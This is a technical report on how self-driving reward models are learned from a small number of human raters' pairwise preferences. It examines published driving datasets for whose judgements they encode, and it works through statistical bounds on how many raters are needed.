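# Driving reward models trained on few raters: whose preferences they learn and how to handle disagreement

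## How a driving reward model is trained from human judgements

A self-driving car runs a program, called a policy, that decides many times a second how to steer and how fast to go. The car's path and speed over a few seconds or a whole drive is called a trajectory. Engineers can train a policy to imitate recorded human drivers. They can also use reinforcement learning, in which the policy tries many trajectories, usually in simulation, and training makes the ones with a higher numerical reward more likely.

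Collisions are easy to count, but good driving also involves how closely to follow, when to overtake and how hard to brake, and few people can write those judgements down as a formula. In *Active preference-based learning of reward functions*, an early work on the problem from 2017, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues noted that people find it difficult to demonstrate an aggressive manoeuvre, or even to say how much reward it should get. Most people can, however, look at two finished trajectories and pick the one they prefer. A reward model is a function fitted to the choices of such people, called raters, and it gives any trajectory a score meant to match human judgement. There are often very few raters, so it matters whose judgement the score reproduces.

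### From judgements to scores

Raters can score a trajectory or compare it with another. The self-driving company Waymo used scores in *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), where expert raters scored three possible five-second trajectories for the same moment from 0 to 10. A score carries more information than a choice between trajectories, but only if all raters use the scale the same way. Song, Li and colleagues (2025) object in *DriveCritic* that nobody can say how a 7 differs from an 8 without a public scoring guide. They instead asked which of two trajectories was better, a judgement called a pairwise preference.

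Marks and rankings convert easily into pairwise preferences. A ranking of five drives yields ten, and a long list of marks yields thousands. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) reuses for its tests a simulated robot-arm task in which one participant's 159 ratings became 9,195 pairs. A large number of preferences is therefore not evidence that many people were asked.

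The usual way from pairs to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write R(A) for the score of trajectory A, normally the sum of the rewards at each step along it. The model gives the probability that a rater prefers A to B as

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give each option a 50% chance of being picked, while a lead of one point gives the higher-scoring option 73%, two points 88% and three points 95%. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the raters' answers as probable as possible. In practice, this means minimising the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log(probability of the rater's answer). If the model gives A a 73% chance and the rater picks A, the loss for that pair is 0.31. If the rater picks B, the loss is 1.31, and the next adjustment pulls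 the two scores closer together or reverses their order.

### Two raters, one pair

The simplest reward models multiply a few measured features of a trajectory by weights and add up the results. Suppose a model has two features, progress and distance to the car ahead, both in units of ten metres, and a car is catching up with a slower one. In trajectory A, the faster car covers 100 metres and ends 10 metres behind the slower car. In trajectory B, it eases off, covers 90 metres and ends 20 metres behind.

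| | Weight on progress | Weight on distance | Score of A | Score of B | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried rater | 2 | 1 | 21 | 20 | 73% |
| Cautious rater | 1 | 3 | 13 | 15 | 12% |

Both raters saw the same gain of ten metres and the same loss of ten metres of safety margin. They rank the pair in opposite order because they weigh those metres differently, and neither has made a mistake. Doubling both of the hurried rater's weights would not change the ranking but would raise the 73% to 88%. The ratio between the weights therefore represents the rater's preference, and their size represents how consistently the rater acts on it.

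Now suppose an engineer trains a single reward model on equal numbers of answers from both people without recording who gave which. This is called pooling. The model's best prediction for this pair is the average, about 43% for A, which is a mild preference for B that neither rater holds. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025), which is mainly about language models, describes pooling as assuming one imaginary user whose preferences equal the population's average.

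The choice of features limits how much two people's reward models can differ. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) fitted a separate model to each of 15 licensed drivers, using four hand-written features: staying in lane, keeping speed, heading and avoiding collisions. The highest-scoring trajectories were almost identical for nearly all the drivers. When a small neural network learned one extra feature per driver, the trajectories began to differ, and prediction improved for 14 of the 15. The initial similarity therefore came at least partly from the four features and does not show that the drivers agreed.

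### From scores to driving

Muslimani and colleagues applied the whole process in Gran Turismo 7, a realistic racing game. Experts watched videos of 79 races, arranged in small groups with the same car, and ranked the races in each group from most aggressive to most timid. The researchers used the resulting 118 pairwise preferences to learn two weights, a bonus for overtaking and a penalty for collisions, and left the rest of the game's reward unchanged. They learned the weights separately with the standard cross-entropy loss and with their own loss, Soft-TAC, which gives less influence to pairs that the reward model gets badly wrong. They then trained new driving policies on each learned reward.

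| Reward | Overtaking bonus | Collision penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Aggressive, cross-entropy | 1.4 | about 0 |
| Aggressive, Soft-TAC | 2.7 | about 0 |
| Timid, cross-entropy | 0 | 0.8 |
| Timid, Soft-TAC | 0 | 2.4 |

Two numbers were enough to produce opposite driving styles. With Soft-TAC, the aggressive policies attempted far more overtaking than the timid ones and finished higher, but they also collided more and left the track more often. Some of the contrast comes from selection, because the researchers chose the saved versions of each policy that showed the intended style most clearly. It is also less certain that the timid rewards fit the human rankings. On a scale from −1 (complete disagreement with the raters) to 1 (complete agreement), the aggressive Soft-TAC rewards score 0.77 and the timid ones about −0.27. Perhaps the researchers measured the timid rewards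 against the aggressive ordering, in which case a negative score would be expected. If they did not, the timid rewards' rankings differ from the raters' more often than they match, and the policies only look timid.

### What a style label means

Traffic psychologists define driving style as a habit. *Trade-off between jerk and time headway as an indicator of driving style* (Itkonen, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2017) adopts the definition "a habitual way of driving" that is characteristic of a driver or a group. In its simulator study, 15 people followed the same lead car but differed in how they traded close, jerky following against distant, smooth following. An automated car has no habits of its own, so the term has a different meaning for automated driving. *From perceived typicality of in-vehicle stylistic cues to autonomous vehicle acceptance* (Pan, Qin and colleagues, 2026) defines automated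 driving style as the pattern of vehicle control that occupants perceive. Aggressive driving means higher speeds, harder acceleration and braking, and shorter gaps, while defensive driving means smoother control and larger margins.

A per-style reward model, such as the racing rewards above, is trained for one such named style. Li, Ren and colleagues (2025) instead collect drives in one style and reward a policy for staying close to them, without a Bradley–Terry model (*Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). *Long-Horizon Consistent and Interaction-Aware World Models for Multi-Style End-to-End Driving* (2026) treats conservative, moderate and aggressive as three settings of one adjustable reward.

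A label such as "aggressive" on a driving reward model can describe how the driving looks or record how people who choose that mode want to be driven. The experts in the Gran Turismo study supplied descriptions, since they sorted videos by how aggressive the driving was and were not asked which they would enjoy. *STAGE* (2026) also learns a description, using pairwise comparisons of drives to fit a continuous value for aggressiveness. *Drive My Way* (2026) comes closer to recording preferences, because it turns a rider's instruction into weights for safety, efficiency and comfort. Experts then revise the weights to reflect what the instruction means, so the weights still partly reflect the experts' idea of what the rider wants.

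Judging how aggressive a drive is can easily be confused with judging how much one likes it, because both kinds of judgement produce the same sort of data and the same formula fits both. But a person who would never choose an aggressive mode can still rank drives by aggressiveness. Pan and colleagues make a related point about their own ratings, that people can judge a drive highly typical of its style even if they don't like it or it doesn't suit them. A reward for aggressiveness also has no natural stopping point, whereas liking usually peaks somewhere, after which more of the same is worse. The aggressive racing reward dropped the collision penalty almost entirely. That fits aggressive racing, but it is surely not what a passenger on a public road wants when pressing a button marked "sport".

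What a reward model learns thus depends on the exact question raters answer. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) applies the same Bradley–Terry formula to driving, but its raters judge which trajectory was more ethically appropriate. The same raters could well judge the same clips differently if asked which car they would rather sit in.

### New scenes, new people, other populations

A reward model is useful only if it predicts judgements people have not yet given. The easiest case is predicting how the same raters would judge new scenes, which researchers test by holding some scenes out of training. Song and colleagues report that their model matches human preferences on 76% of test pairs, but one author labelled all of those pairs, so the figure measures agreement with that author on new scenes.

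Generalising to new people is a separate task, in which the model must predict the choices of someone who gave no training data but belongs to the same population as the raters, such as another licensed driver from the same city. Testing this requires holding out people as well as scenes. Barreto and colleagues call prediction for known raters intra-user generalisation and prediction for anyone in the population inter-user generalisation. A model can do well at the first and badly at the second. In the example above, a model trained only on the hurried rater could predict that rater's choices on many new roads and still be wrong about the cautious rater's choices on most of them.

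The problem is harder when the raters and the users come from different populations. If the raters are professional test drivers and the passengers are elderly people going to hospital appointments, even a model that predicts every test driver correctly may still predict the passengers' preferences badly. Barreto and colleagues warn that an average over raters is a good guide only where the raters represent the target users. Adding more test drivers would not help, because developers need judgements from the passengers or an argument for why the two groups should want the same thing. Separate models for each driving style also face this problem, since the people who choose an aggressive mode may resemble neither the raters nor drivers in general.

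### Why raters disagree

The pooled prediction of 43% came from two people with firm and opposite preferences, but the model would predict the same if both had found the trajectories nearly equal or had clicked carelessly. The Bradley–Terry formula treats all three cases as chance variation around one pair of scores. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined preference data for language models and found that most disagreements came from things such as an underspecified task or the style of a response, which standard reward modelling fails to account for. The mix of causes may be different in driving data, where there are at least four sources of disagreement to consider.

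The first is rating error, which is disagreement that would vanish if raters saw clearly, paid attention and used the scale the same way. It can be substantial. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) cites a study in which people contradicted their own earlier answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Teams can reduce rating error by training raters better, giving them rest breaks, removing careless raters and averaging repeated answers. They can estimate it by showing a rater the same pair again some days later. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) recommends such repeats for telling random error from subjective disagreement, but notes that few projects collect them. Repeats will not catch a rater who misjudges distances the same way every time.

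Even careful raters have to guess when a scene is unclear, for example when the clip does not show whether a pedestrian is about to step out. Retraining them does not help because the information is missing. Researchers can instead add camera views, lengthen the clip or discard the pair. Song and colleagues discarded pairs that were too ambiguous to judge. But a pair can also feel ambiguous because both choices are reasonable, and discarding such pairs will make people look more alike in the dataset than they are.

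Raters differ in taste when they understand the same scene but prefer different driving, as the hurried and the cautious rater do. They give the same two answers when asked again, and averaging those answers produces a compromise that may suit neither. If researchers record who gave each answer, they can fit a model to each person or group, or choose openly how to weigh one preference against another.

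Finally, raters can want the same kind of ride but disagree about what the rules require, for example when a car must leave its lane to pass a stopped van. One widely used automatic driving score counts a lane-keeping violation once a car has been more than half a metre from the centre of its lane for over two seconds, but Song and colleagues' annotator often approved of human drivers who briefly left their lane to get past an obstacle. A rater who believes the law forbids crossing the line will mark such a drive down, however pleasant it is, while one who believes the law allows it will not. Counting votes is a poor way to settle what the law says, so someone with the authority to decide should do so, and the answer should go into the raters' instructions.

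Mistaking either of the last two sources for the other does harm. Harvey and colleagues recommend clearer instructions wherever a judgement depends on a rater's own values or assumptions. This is good advice for the stopped van, but for following distance on an empty motorway, where several gaps are lawful and safe, clearer instructions would replace the raters' preferences with those of whoever wrote the instructions.

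## Who supplied the judgements in published driving work

Published projects rarely include records of who judged what, which are needed to tell a careless answer from a firm preference. Across preference-based reinforcement learning, researchers often use no human raters. Muslimani and colleagues list eleven papers from 2018 to 2025 with no human experiments. In such work, a computer typically labels the trajectories using a reward function the researchers already have.

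The table shows what four driving projects report. The Gran Turismo 7 study, DriveCritic and Waymo's WOD-E2E appeared earlier in this report. The fourth, *DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026), reuses DriveCritic's test pairs and adds a larger dataset of its own.

| Judgements | Who made them | How many people | Overlap and disagreements | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muslimani and colleagues, fast | Nobody (lap times) | None | None possible | New cars, new track |
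| Muslimani and colleagues, aggressive and timid | "Domain experts" | Not stated | One ranking per group of races | New cars |
| Song and colleagues, training pairs | A fixed assumption and GPT-5 | None | None recorded | Not a test set |
| Song and colleagues, test pairs | The main author | One | No overlap; ambiguous pairs discarded | New scenes, same author |
| Sun and colleagues, own clips | Human annotators | Not stated in the dataset description | Not stated in the dataset description | New scenes |
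| Xu and colleagues | Expert labellers | Not given in the overview of the labels | Not given in the overview of the labels | New scenes |

None of the entries in the last column is a test on new people.

### Gran Turismo 7

Muslimani and colleagues trained rewards for fast, aggressive and timid racing. They used no human raters for the fast reward. Instead, they took 56 solo drives by the game's built-in drivers, drew random groups of five and had a program rank each group by lap time. This produced 1,429 distinct pairs out of a possible 1,540. These labels contain no rating error or personal taste because they depend only on lap time.

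Even so, a reward model can match its raters' labels closely and still produce driving they would rate lower. The researchers learned only the weight on progress along the track and kept the rest of the game's reward unchanged. The default weight is 1. The standard cross-entropy loss gave about 0.5, while Soft-TAC gave between 4 and 8. Both learned rewards ranked the labelled drives almost perfectly, with agreement of 0.965 and 0.97 on the scale from −1 to 1. But cars trained with the cross-entropy reward lapped in about 278 seconds and cars trained with the Soft-TAC reward in about 271, compared with 276 for the default reward. Every label favoured speed, yet the cross-entropy reward made the car slower, presumably because the small weight on progress let the unchanged parts of the reward dominate.

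For the other two rewards, people did rank the races, but the researchers had decided what "aggressive" and "timid" meant. Aggressive driving meant trying to overtake often, which might bring more collisions and more trips off the track, and timid driving meant keeping away from other cars and going more slowly. The researchers are less clear about who did the ranking. They mention "domain experts" in the appendix, without giving a number, but write "we expressed preferences" in the main text. In the same paper's experiments with a simulated moon lander, the domain expert is one of the authors, who labelled 148 pairs of clips alone, so the racing experts may well have been authors too.

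The 79 races came in 21 groups: twelve of three, seven of five and two of four. Ranking every group once yields 36 + 70 + 12 = 118 pairs, which is the published total. So if several experts ranked the same group, they settled on one order before anyone trained a reward model, and any disagreements between them are lost. Both styles used the same 118 pairs, presumably read forwards for aggressive and backwards for timid, which would make timid driving the least aggressive driving in the set.

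The aggressive Soft-TAC reward had almost no collision penalty, and the timid one had no overtaking bonus. The researchers tested policies trained with each reward in three-lap races, with the car starting behind all 19 opponents. The table gives averages over all 552 cars in the game.

| Reward | Saved policies chosen for | Overtaking attempts | Collisions | Times off track | Finishing place (0 = first, 19 = last) |
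|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Aggression | 4.0 | 9.3 | 3.7 | 16.0 |
| Aggressive | Aggression | 4.0 | 24.1 | 7.9 | 16.6 |
| Default | Timidity | 2.7 | 4.4 | 2.5 | 17.0 |
| Timid | Timidity | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 18.2 |

The two default rows use the same reward, but the researchers picked saved versions of the policy by different criteria, and that choice alone roughly doubled the collisions. The fair comparison is therefore between each learned reward and the default row beside it. Cars trained with the timid reward did drive more timidly, with fewer overtaking attempts, fewer collisions and a worse finishing place. Although the aggressive reward's overtaking bonus was more than five times the default, cars trained with it attempted to overtake no more often and finished no higher. They hit other cars two and a half times as often and left the track twice as often.

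Whether this driving counts as "aggressive" depends on whose definition one uses. The researchers' definition guided the ranking of the races, the choice of the two features the reward could weigh, the selection of policies and the measures of success. The experiment shows that a definition can be preserved from ranking to driving, but it gives no evidence that other people share that definition. A keen player who asks for aggressive driving may want bold, clean passes and consider 24 collisions in three laps bad driving.

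The study tests how well its rewards carry over to new conditions. The labelled races used 19 cars, and the policies drove all 552. The fast reward, learned on a high-speed circuit, also gave faster laps than the default on a second, more technical track. The researchers also drew random samples of 25 to 100 of the 118 pairs and found that their measure of agreement hardly changed on average. They conclude that the measure works with small datasets. The samples support this for fewer pairs from the same judges, but they don't test fewer judges. Muslimani and colleagues make a similar point in their ethical statement, advising that preferences should represent the target population.

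### DriveCritic

Song and colleagues are much clearer about their rater. The main author, who had more than five years of research experience in autonomous driving, labelled all 1,166 test pairs and refined a written guideline while doing so. A later check ensured that every label followed the guideline. The researchers acknowledge that relying on one annotator may bias the labels.

Each pair compares a drive recorded from a trained human operator with an alternative from a fixed library. In 663 of the test pairs, one trajectory keeps to its lane and the other makes more progress. In the remaining 503, the trajectories differ only in progress, and the alternative always gets further than the human. The author preferred the human drive in 608 of the lane-keeping pairs (92%) and 304 of the progress pairs (60%).

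The author sided with the human driver in 912 of 1,166 pairs, or 78%, so a rule of always choosing the recorded drive would beat DriveCritic's 76%. The rule is no substitute for the model, because a car on the road has no recorded drive to copy and the model's input didn't identify which trajectory was the human's. But the rule's score shows that the labels mostly record one researcher's approval of how trained operators drove, and they leave out the views of people who find such operators too slow or too brisk.

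The researchers labelled the 4,564 training pairs without having a person judge each one. For the 2,626 lane-keeping pairs, they assumed that the human drive was better. If the author would have judged these pairs like the test pairs, the author would reject about 220 of those labels. For the 1,938 progress pairs, they used GPT-5, a language model that can also read images, and gave it instructions distilled from the author's guideline. GPT-5 matched 82% of the author's verified labels with those instructions, but only 55% of the test set with the general prompt that the researchers used to compare models. The two figures may not cover the same pairs, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that GPT-5 matched the author largely because the researchers gave it the author's criteria.

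It is also unclear how much of the remaining 24% is model error. The researchers checked the model's consistency by swapping the order of the two trajectories, and it gave the same answer in 82% of pairs. They report no such check on the author. If the author would reverse 10% of the choices on another day, even a perfect model of the author's taste could not score much above 90%. They also do not report how many pairs they discarded as too ambiguous.

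### What happened when DriveJudge reused the pairs

DriveJudge scores driving automatically. A vision-language model looks at a scene and decides which of seven rules are relevant, such as keeping to the lane or making progress. Ordinary code then scores the trajectory on those rules and averages the results. Sun and colleagues, two of whom also worked on DriveCritic, tested DriveJudge on DriveCritic's pairs. They say GPT-4 produced the labels and humans verified them. DriveCritic, by Song and colleagues, instead reports that GPT-5 labelled part of the training set and that one person, the main author, labelled the whole test set, which the DriveJudge paper does not mention.

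The later team also removed more pairs as ambiguous and kept 862 of the 1,166. They explain that in many pairs both trajectories were safe and about equally good, for instance when one car crept forward and the other stayed still. That reason is sensible, but it applies whether the author chose the faster or the slower trajectory. The published figures suggest that the team removed only pairs in which the author chose the slower one.

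There are 304 missing pairs, exactly the number of progress pairs in which the author preferred the slower human drive. This could be a coincidence, but two other results also suggest that those are the missing pairs. Sun and colleagues report the accuracy of a simple measure that prefers whichever trajectory is closer to the recorded human drive. One trajectory in every pair is the human drive, so the measure always picks it. It is right in 70.53% of the 862 pairs, which is 608 pairs. In the full set the author preferred the human drive 912 times, so all 304 missing pairs must have been among those 912. The remaining 608 also matches the number of lane-keeping pairs in which the author preferred the human drive.

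The other result is for EPDMS, the rule-based driving score that DriveCritic set out to improve on. In a progress pair, EPDMS gives the higher score to the trajectory that gets further, so it is wrong whenever the author preferred the slower one. Its accuracy was 41% on the full set (about 483 correct pairs) and 57% on the reduced set (about 487), so almost all the removed pairs were ones EPDMS had got wrong.

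If the labels themselves did not change, the reduced test contains 199 progress pairs, and the faster trajectory is the correct answer in all of them. DriveJudge's larger version scores 83% on this test and DriveCritic 76%. The comparison between the two models may still be fair, since both face the same pairs. But the test no longer penalises a judge for always favouring more progress when the other rules are satisfied, and it leaves out the cases where the author preferred the slower trajectory. It would also include few of the choices made by the cautious rater in the earlier example. Even with one rater and no recorded disagreement, deciding which judgements count as ambiguous can change whose preferences a benchmark rewards.

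For their own dataset, Sun and colleagues searched a public collection of more than 300,000 clips for moments when human drivers scored badly on the rules. Annotators then said whether the driving was reasonable in its context, yes or no, with a short explanation. They labelled 10,732 segments, which the researchers cut into 33,577 two-second windows, so there were about a third as many judgements as windows. The annotators called the driving reasonable in 77% of the 1,083 test windows. A program that labelled every window reasonable would therefore be right 77% of the time, and DriveJudge reaches 84% at its best setting.

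Raters probably agree more when asked whether driving is reasonable than when asked which drive is better, since people with different tastes can accept many of the same drives. But their answers reveal less about those tastes, because the hurried and the cautious rater could both call trajectories A and B reasonable and still want their cars to drive differently. The dataset description doesn't give the number of annotators or mention any repeated labels, so the extent of agreement is a guess.

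### Waymo's expert labellers

Xu and colleagues built WOD-E2E from 4,021 driving segments of 20 seconds each, chosen because something rare happens in them, such as a flock of birds in the road or a scooter falling over. They estimate that such situations make up less than 0.03% of driving. Waymo made sure that at least one of the three trajectories rated for each chosen moment scored above 6 out of 10. The labels for 479 validation segments are public, but Waymo withholds the test labels and uses them to rank entries in a public challenge.

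The raters follow a rubric that deducts points for faults, which partly answers the objection by Song and colleagues that the marks have no clear meaning. A rubric can reduce rating error, but it also fixes how many points to deduct for each fault, which is partly a matter of taste. If it deducts one point for hesitating and two for hard braking, a rater who much prefers hard braking to hesitation must still give the hesitant drive the higher mark. Close agreement between such raters would show that they had learned the rubric, but not that passengers weigh the faults in the same way.

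Waymo uses the marks to calculate a Rater Feedback Score for any trajectory that a driving system proposes. In outline, the formula is

Rater Feedback Score = (mark of the closest rated trajectory) × (closeness to it)

Closeness is 1 when the proposed trajectory stays near the rated one and falls as the two move apart. A proposal that closely follows a trajectory marked 8 therefore scores 8. The older measure, average distance from the path the driver actually took, treats that path as the only right answer. Under the Rater Feedback Score, braking and swerving can both score well if the raters gave both high marks. But the same three marks apply to every passenger, so the score does not account for different kinds of passenger.

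In their overview of the labels, Xu and colleagues call the raters expert labellers but don't say how many there were or how closely they agreed. If two experts typically differ by a whole point on the same trajectory, a driving system's lead of a tenth of a point in the challenge's rankings could depend on which expert marked which scene, unless the differences average out over many scenes. The choice of scenes may reduce disagreement, because people probably agree more about avoiding a falling scooter than about how closely to follow a lorry. But that choice also means that good results on WOD-E2E would be weak evidence of how well a system handles everyday matters such as following distance, the kind of thing a style setting is meant to change.

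### Labels from takeovers, rules and language models

Several other projects get their labels without asking a pool of raters to compare drives. Li, Ren and colleagues fine-tuned a trajectory model on style data that began with takeovers, moments when a human driver took control from the automated system. Inspectors then reviewed the material. A takeover may reflect a real objection, since the driver had to act. But it shows only that one person disliked what the car was doing or seemed about to do. The driver may have feared a collision, been in a hurry or wanted another lane. An inspector who infers a driving style from the takeover adds a second person's judgement to the driver's.

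*StyleDrive* (Hao, Jing and colleagues, 2025) labels recorded drives by style with a combination of rules and a vision-language model. *STAGE*, which fits a continuous value for aggressiveness, also gets its pairwise comparisons from rules that its developers wrote by hand. Like the lap times in Gran Turismo 7, these judgements are consistent and cheap to produce, and a reader can inspect the rules. But there are no raters to generalise from, so a model trained this way predicts people's preferences only if the developers guessed them well, and only new data from people can show whether they did.

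In *Gen-Drive* (2024), a vision-language model helps produce the pairwise preferences, which reduces human labelling. The model's choices may reflect a blend of opinions in its training data, but nobody can say which population they represent. Agreement with a human checker, such as GPT-5's 82% in DriveCritic, measures how well the labels match that checker's judgements, not those of drivers in general.

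*WorldLens* (2025) has the most explicit procedure for disagreements among these projects, although its annotators rated computer-generated driving videos rather than a car's choice of trajectory. Two groups rated the videos, then re-rated those on which they disagreed. This is a good way to catch slips and misread instructions. Applied to driving style, it would also put pressure on raters with different tastes to agree, and the final labels would look more unanimous than the raters were. Keeping the first-round ratings alongside the final ones would avoid this problem by letting later researchers see which disagreements remained after re-rating.

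### Predicting other people's labels

Muslimani and colleagues came close to a test on new people, though outside driving. Their data came from seven people who rated clips of a simulated robot arm called Reacher and six who rated clips of a simulated hopping leg called Hopper. Each person rated between 113 and 159 clips. The researchers kept each person's ratings separate, which the driving datasets do not do, and trained a reward model for each person.

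They then scored each model by the task's own reward, such as how well the arm reached its target. On Reacher, where scores closer to zero are better, the standard loss gave −14 with the first participant's ratings and −53 with the second's. The second person may have rated carelessly or wanted the arm to move differently. The training method could also explain the gap, because Soft-TAC raised the score to −21 using the same ratings from the second person. Task reward cannot separate these explanations, because it measures success at a goal that the designers chose. The researchers did not use one participant's model to predict another's ratings. They could have run a small test of generalisation to new people by training on six of the Reacher participants, predicting the seventh's ratings, and repeating this for each person.

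Driving projects could run the same test if they recorded an anonymous identifier with each judgement and had some people rate the same drives. Published descriptions of raters can show how broad a claim a result supports, but they cannot show that the raters' judgements were unusual. One careful author might agree with nearly every driver on some questions, such as whether to edge around a stopped van, and with hardly anyone on others. Telling these questions apart requires many people to judge the same drives, as in the Reasonable Crowd dataset.

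## How many raters a reward model needs, in theory

Asking many people to judge the same drives costs money, so a team has to decide beforehand how many raters to use. If the team has a figure for how much drivers disagree, which statistical theory alone can't provide, it can calculate how far the results from a few raters may differ from those for the whole population. It can also calculate whether to spend more on labels from each rater or on additional raters.

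### A limit on the error

Suppose a team has a finished reward model and wants to know how well it predicts choices across a population, such as all licensed drivers in a city. The team picks m people at random, asks each of them to judge n pairs of trajectories, and calculates the model's average loss on the mn answers. The average for the whole population will be somewhat different. Proposition 1 of Barreto and colleagues limits the gap between the two averages:

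gap ≤ 1/(3m) × [g + √(g² + 18gm × (W/n + B))]

The term g depends on the confidence level the team chooses. At 95%, it is ln(2/0.05), or about 3.69. The proof by Barreto and colleagues only requires the loss to lie between 0 and 1, so they cap and rescale the cross-entropy loss to fit that range. The easiest such loss to picture is the share of pairs that the model predicts wrongly.

B is the variation between raters, measured as the variance of their personal error rates. W is the variation within a rater, meaning how much the loss changes from one pair to the next for the same person. Suppose the model gets 14% of pairs wrong for half the population and 42% wrong for the other half, which makes 28% overall. Everyone's rate is 14 percentage points from the average, so B is 0.14², or about 0.02. W is about 0.18, much larger than B, because each prediction is either right or wrong.

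Only W is divided by n. As each person gives more labels, the team learns that person's error rate more precisely and W/n shrinks towards zero. B stays the same, because knowing five people's error rates exactly does not reveal a sixth person's. With five raters, the bound falls from 0.84 with one label each to 0.59 with ten and 0.548 with 200, but never below 0.546.

Adding raters shrinks the whole bound. With unlimited labels from each rater, it falls from 0.55 for 5 raters to 0.08 for 50 and 0.02 for 500. In large pools the bound is close to √(2g(W/n + B)/m), so it falls roughly as one over the square root of m, and a team needs four times as many raters to halve it. Between 5 and 500 raters it falls 28-fold, more than the tenfold that square-root scaling alone would give, because part of the formula shrinks as 1/m and matters most in small pools.

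The proof shows why people count for more than labels. Barreto and colleagues first average each rater's n losses into a single number. One person's answers are related to each other, but the m averages are independent because the team picked the people independently. Each average has variance V = W/n + B. Bernstein's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent, bounded numbers, then gives

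P(gap > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−mε² / (2V + 2ε/3))

Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for ε gives the bound. In this argument, the mn labels count as only m independent observations, however large n is.

### What a thousand labels are worth

Survey researchers met the same problem long ago, since people in one village or school tend to give similar answers. Zins and Burgard (2020), in *Considering interviewer and design effects when planning sample sizes*, use a formula that Leslie Kish published in 1965 for the precision lost in this way. Kalton, Brick and Lê, in *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*, define the effective sample size as the number of independently chosen people who would give an equally precise estimate. For raters, the two ideas combine into

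effective sample size = mn / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here r is the correlation between two answers from the same rater. It equals B/(B + W), the share of the variation that is between people, which is 0.02/0.20 = 0.1 in the example above. Five raters who give 200 labels each supply 1,000 labels, but an average estimated from these is only as precise as one from 1,000/20.9, or about 48, independent labels. More labels from the same five raters cannot raise that number above m/r, which is 50. At the same r, the 1,166 test pairs that one author labelled for DriveCritic would be equivalent to about ten independent labels.

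The table shows different ways to divide 1,000 labels, with W = 0.18 and B = 0.02. The margin of error is the usual 95% estimate, 1.96 × √(V/m), which is rough when there are only five raters.

| Raters | Labels each | Bound on the gap | Usual margin of error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 0.548 | 0.127 | 48 |
| 50 | 20 | 0.094 | 0.047 | 345 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.067 | 0.038 | 526 |
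| 500 | 2 | 0.043 | 0.029 | 909 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.040 | 0.028 | 1,000 |

One label from each of 1,000 people does best on all three measures, and Barreto and colleagues also recommend this for a fixed number of labels. But most of the improvement comes from the first raters added. Going from 5 raters to 50 cuts the margin of error by almost two thirds, while going from 500 to 1,000 hardly changes it.

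Real datasets differ just as much in how many raters they have and how many labels each rater gives. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) uses two collections of preferences about language models. In one, 40 people supplied about 3,750 pairs each. In the other, 1,287 people each had about six conversations with a model. If r were 0.1 in both, the 150,000 pairs in the first collection would be equivalent to about 400 independent labels. The second collection is about a twentieth of the size, counting each conversation as one label, but would be equivalent to about 5,100.

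### A ceiling, not a forecast

The bound of 0.55 for five raters can be much larger than the error a team should expect. In the example, the gap can't exceed 14 percentage points once each rater has given unlimited labels. The worst case is a pool drawn entirely from one half of the population, which happens to 1 in 16 five-rater pools. The team would then measure 14% or 42% instead of 28%. Part of the bound is slack. If everyone had the same error rate, five raters with unlimited labels would reveal it exactly, but the formula would still give 0.49. The bound is more useful for comparing ways of spending a budget than for predicting the error of any one of them.

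In another respect the bound is too low. It applies to a model that the team fixed before seeing the raters' answers, whereas training picks a model because it fits those answers. Proposition 2 of Barreto and colleagues accounts for this by limiting how much worse the trained model can be than the best model available to the training process. It replaces g with a larger number that grows with the logarithm of the number of meaningfully different models available. With a million such models, B = 0.02 and unlimited labels, the limit is about 0.10 for 500 raters. For five raters it is above 1, which gives no information because the loss cannot exceed 1. A team can avoid this increase by testing on people who gave no training data. Proposition 1 then applies, and m is the number of people in the test.

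Barreto and colleagues also ran a simulation in which each rater liked or disliked 13 features of a text, such as its length. Their reward model, which learns personal weights, predicted the preferences of 500 new simulated users better when it was trained on more raters. This agrees with the theory, but the simulation drew the raters and the new users from the same population, which is not guaranteed in a real project.

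### When people cost more than labels

One label per person is the best use of a fixed number of labels, but teams have budgets in money, and recruiting and briefing a rater can cost far more than one extra answer. Medical researchers choose between more patients and more measurements per patient in the same way. *Employing multiple synchronous outcome samples per subject to improve study efficiency* gives the best number of measurements per person as

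n = √(c/s × (1 − r)/r)

where c is the cost of adding a person and s the cost of one measurement. In its worked example, a person costs 60 and a measurement 10. The total cost of the study falls from 12,180 with one measurement each to 8,400 with four, and then rises again. *Efficient design of partially nested randomized trials* derives the same formula for the size of therapy groups.

Suppose that recruiting a driving rater costs as much as 100 labels and r is 0.1. The formula then gives an optimum of 30 labels per rater. A budget equal to the price of 13,000 labels would pay for 100 people at 30 labels each, which is equivalent to about 770 independent labels. The same money would buy one label from each of 128 people, equivalent to 128 independent labels, or 2,500 labels from each of five people, equivalent to just under 50. For short clips on a website, where a new rater costs little,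 the best number of labels per rater is much closer to one. Researchers who bring people into a driving simulator should ask each of them for many judgements.

The team has other reasons to ask each person for more than one label. If everyone gives a single label, the team cannot separate W from B, so it cannot estimate r, and it learns almost nothing about individuals. *P-GenRM* (2026) adapts a language-model reward to each user. Its accuracy was 60% with one preference pair per user, 65% with two and 73% with three, with no further gain from a fourth.

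### How often a small panel backs the minority

Suppose 60% of a population prefers the gentler of two ways to follow a lorry and 40% prefers the brisker one. A team asks five people chosen at random and goes with the majority. The team gets the population's preference wrong if at least three of the five prefer the brisker way, which has about a 32% chance of happening (23.0% for exactly three, 7.7% for four and 1.0% for five). The table shows the chance of a wrong majority for other panel sizes and other splits of opinion.

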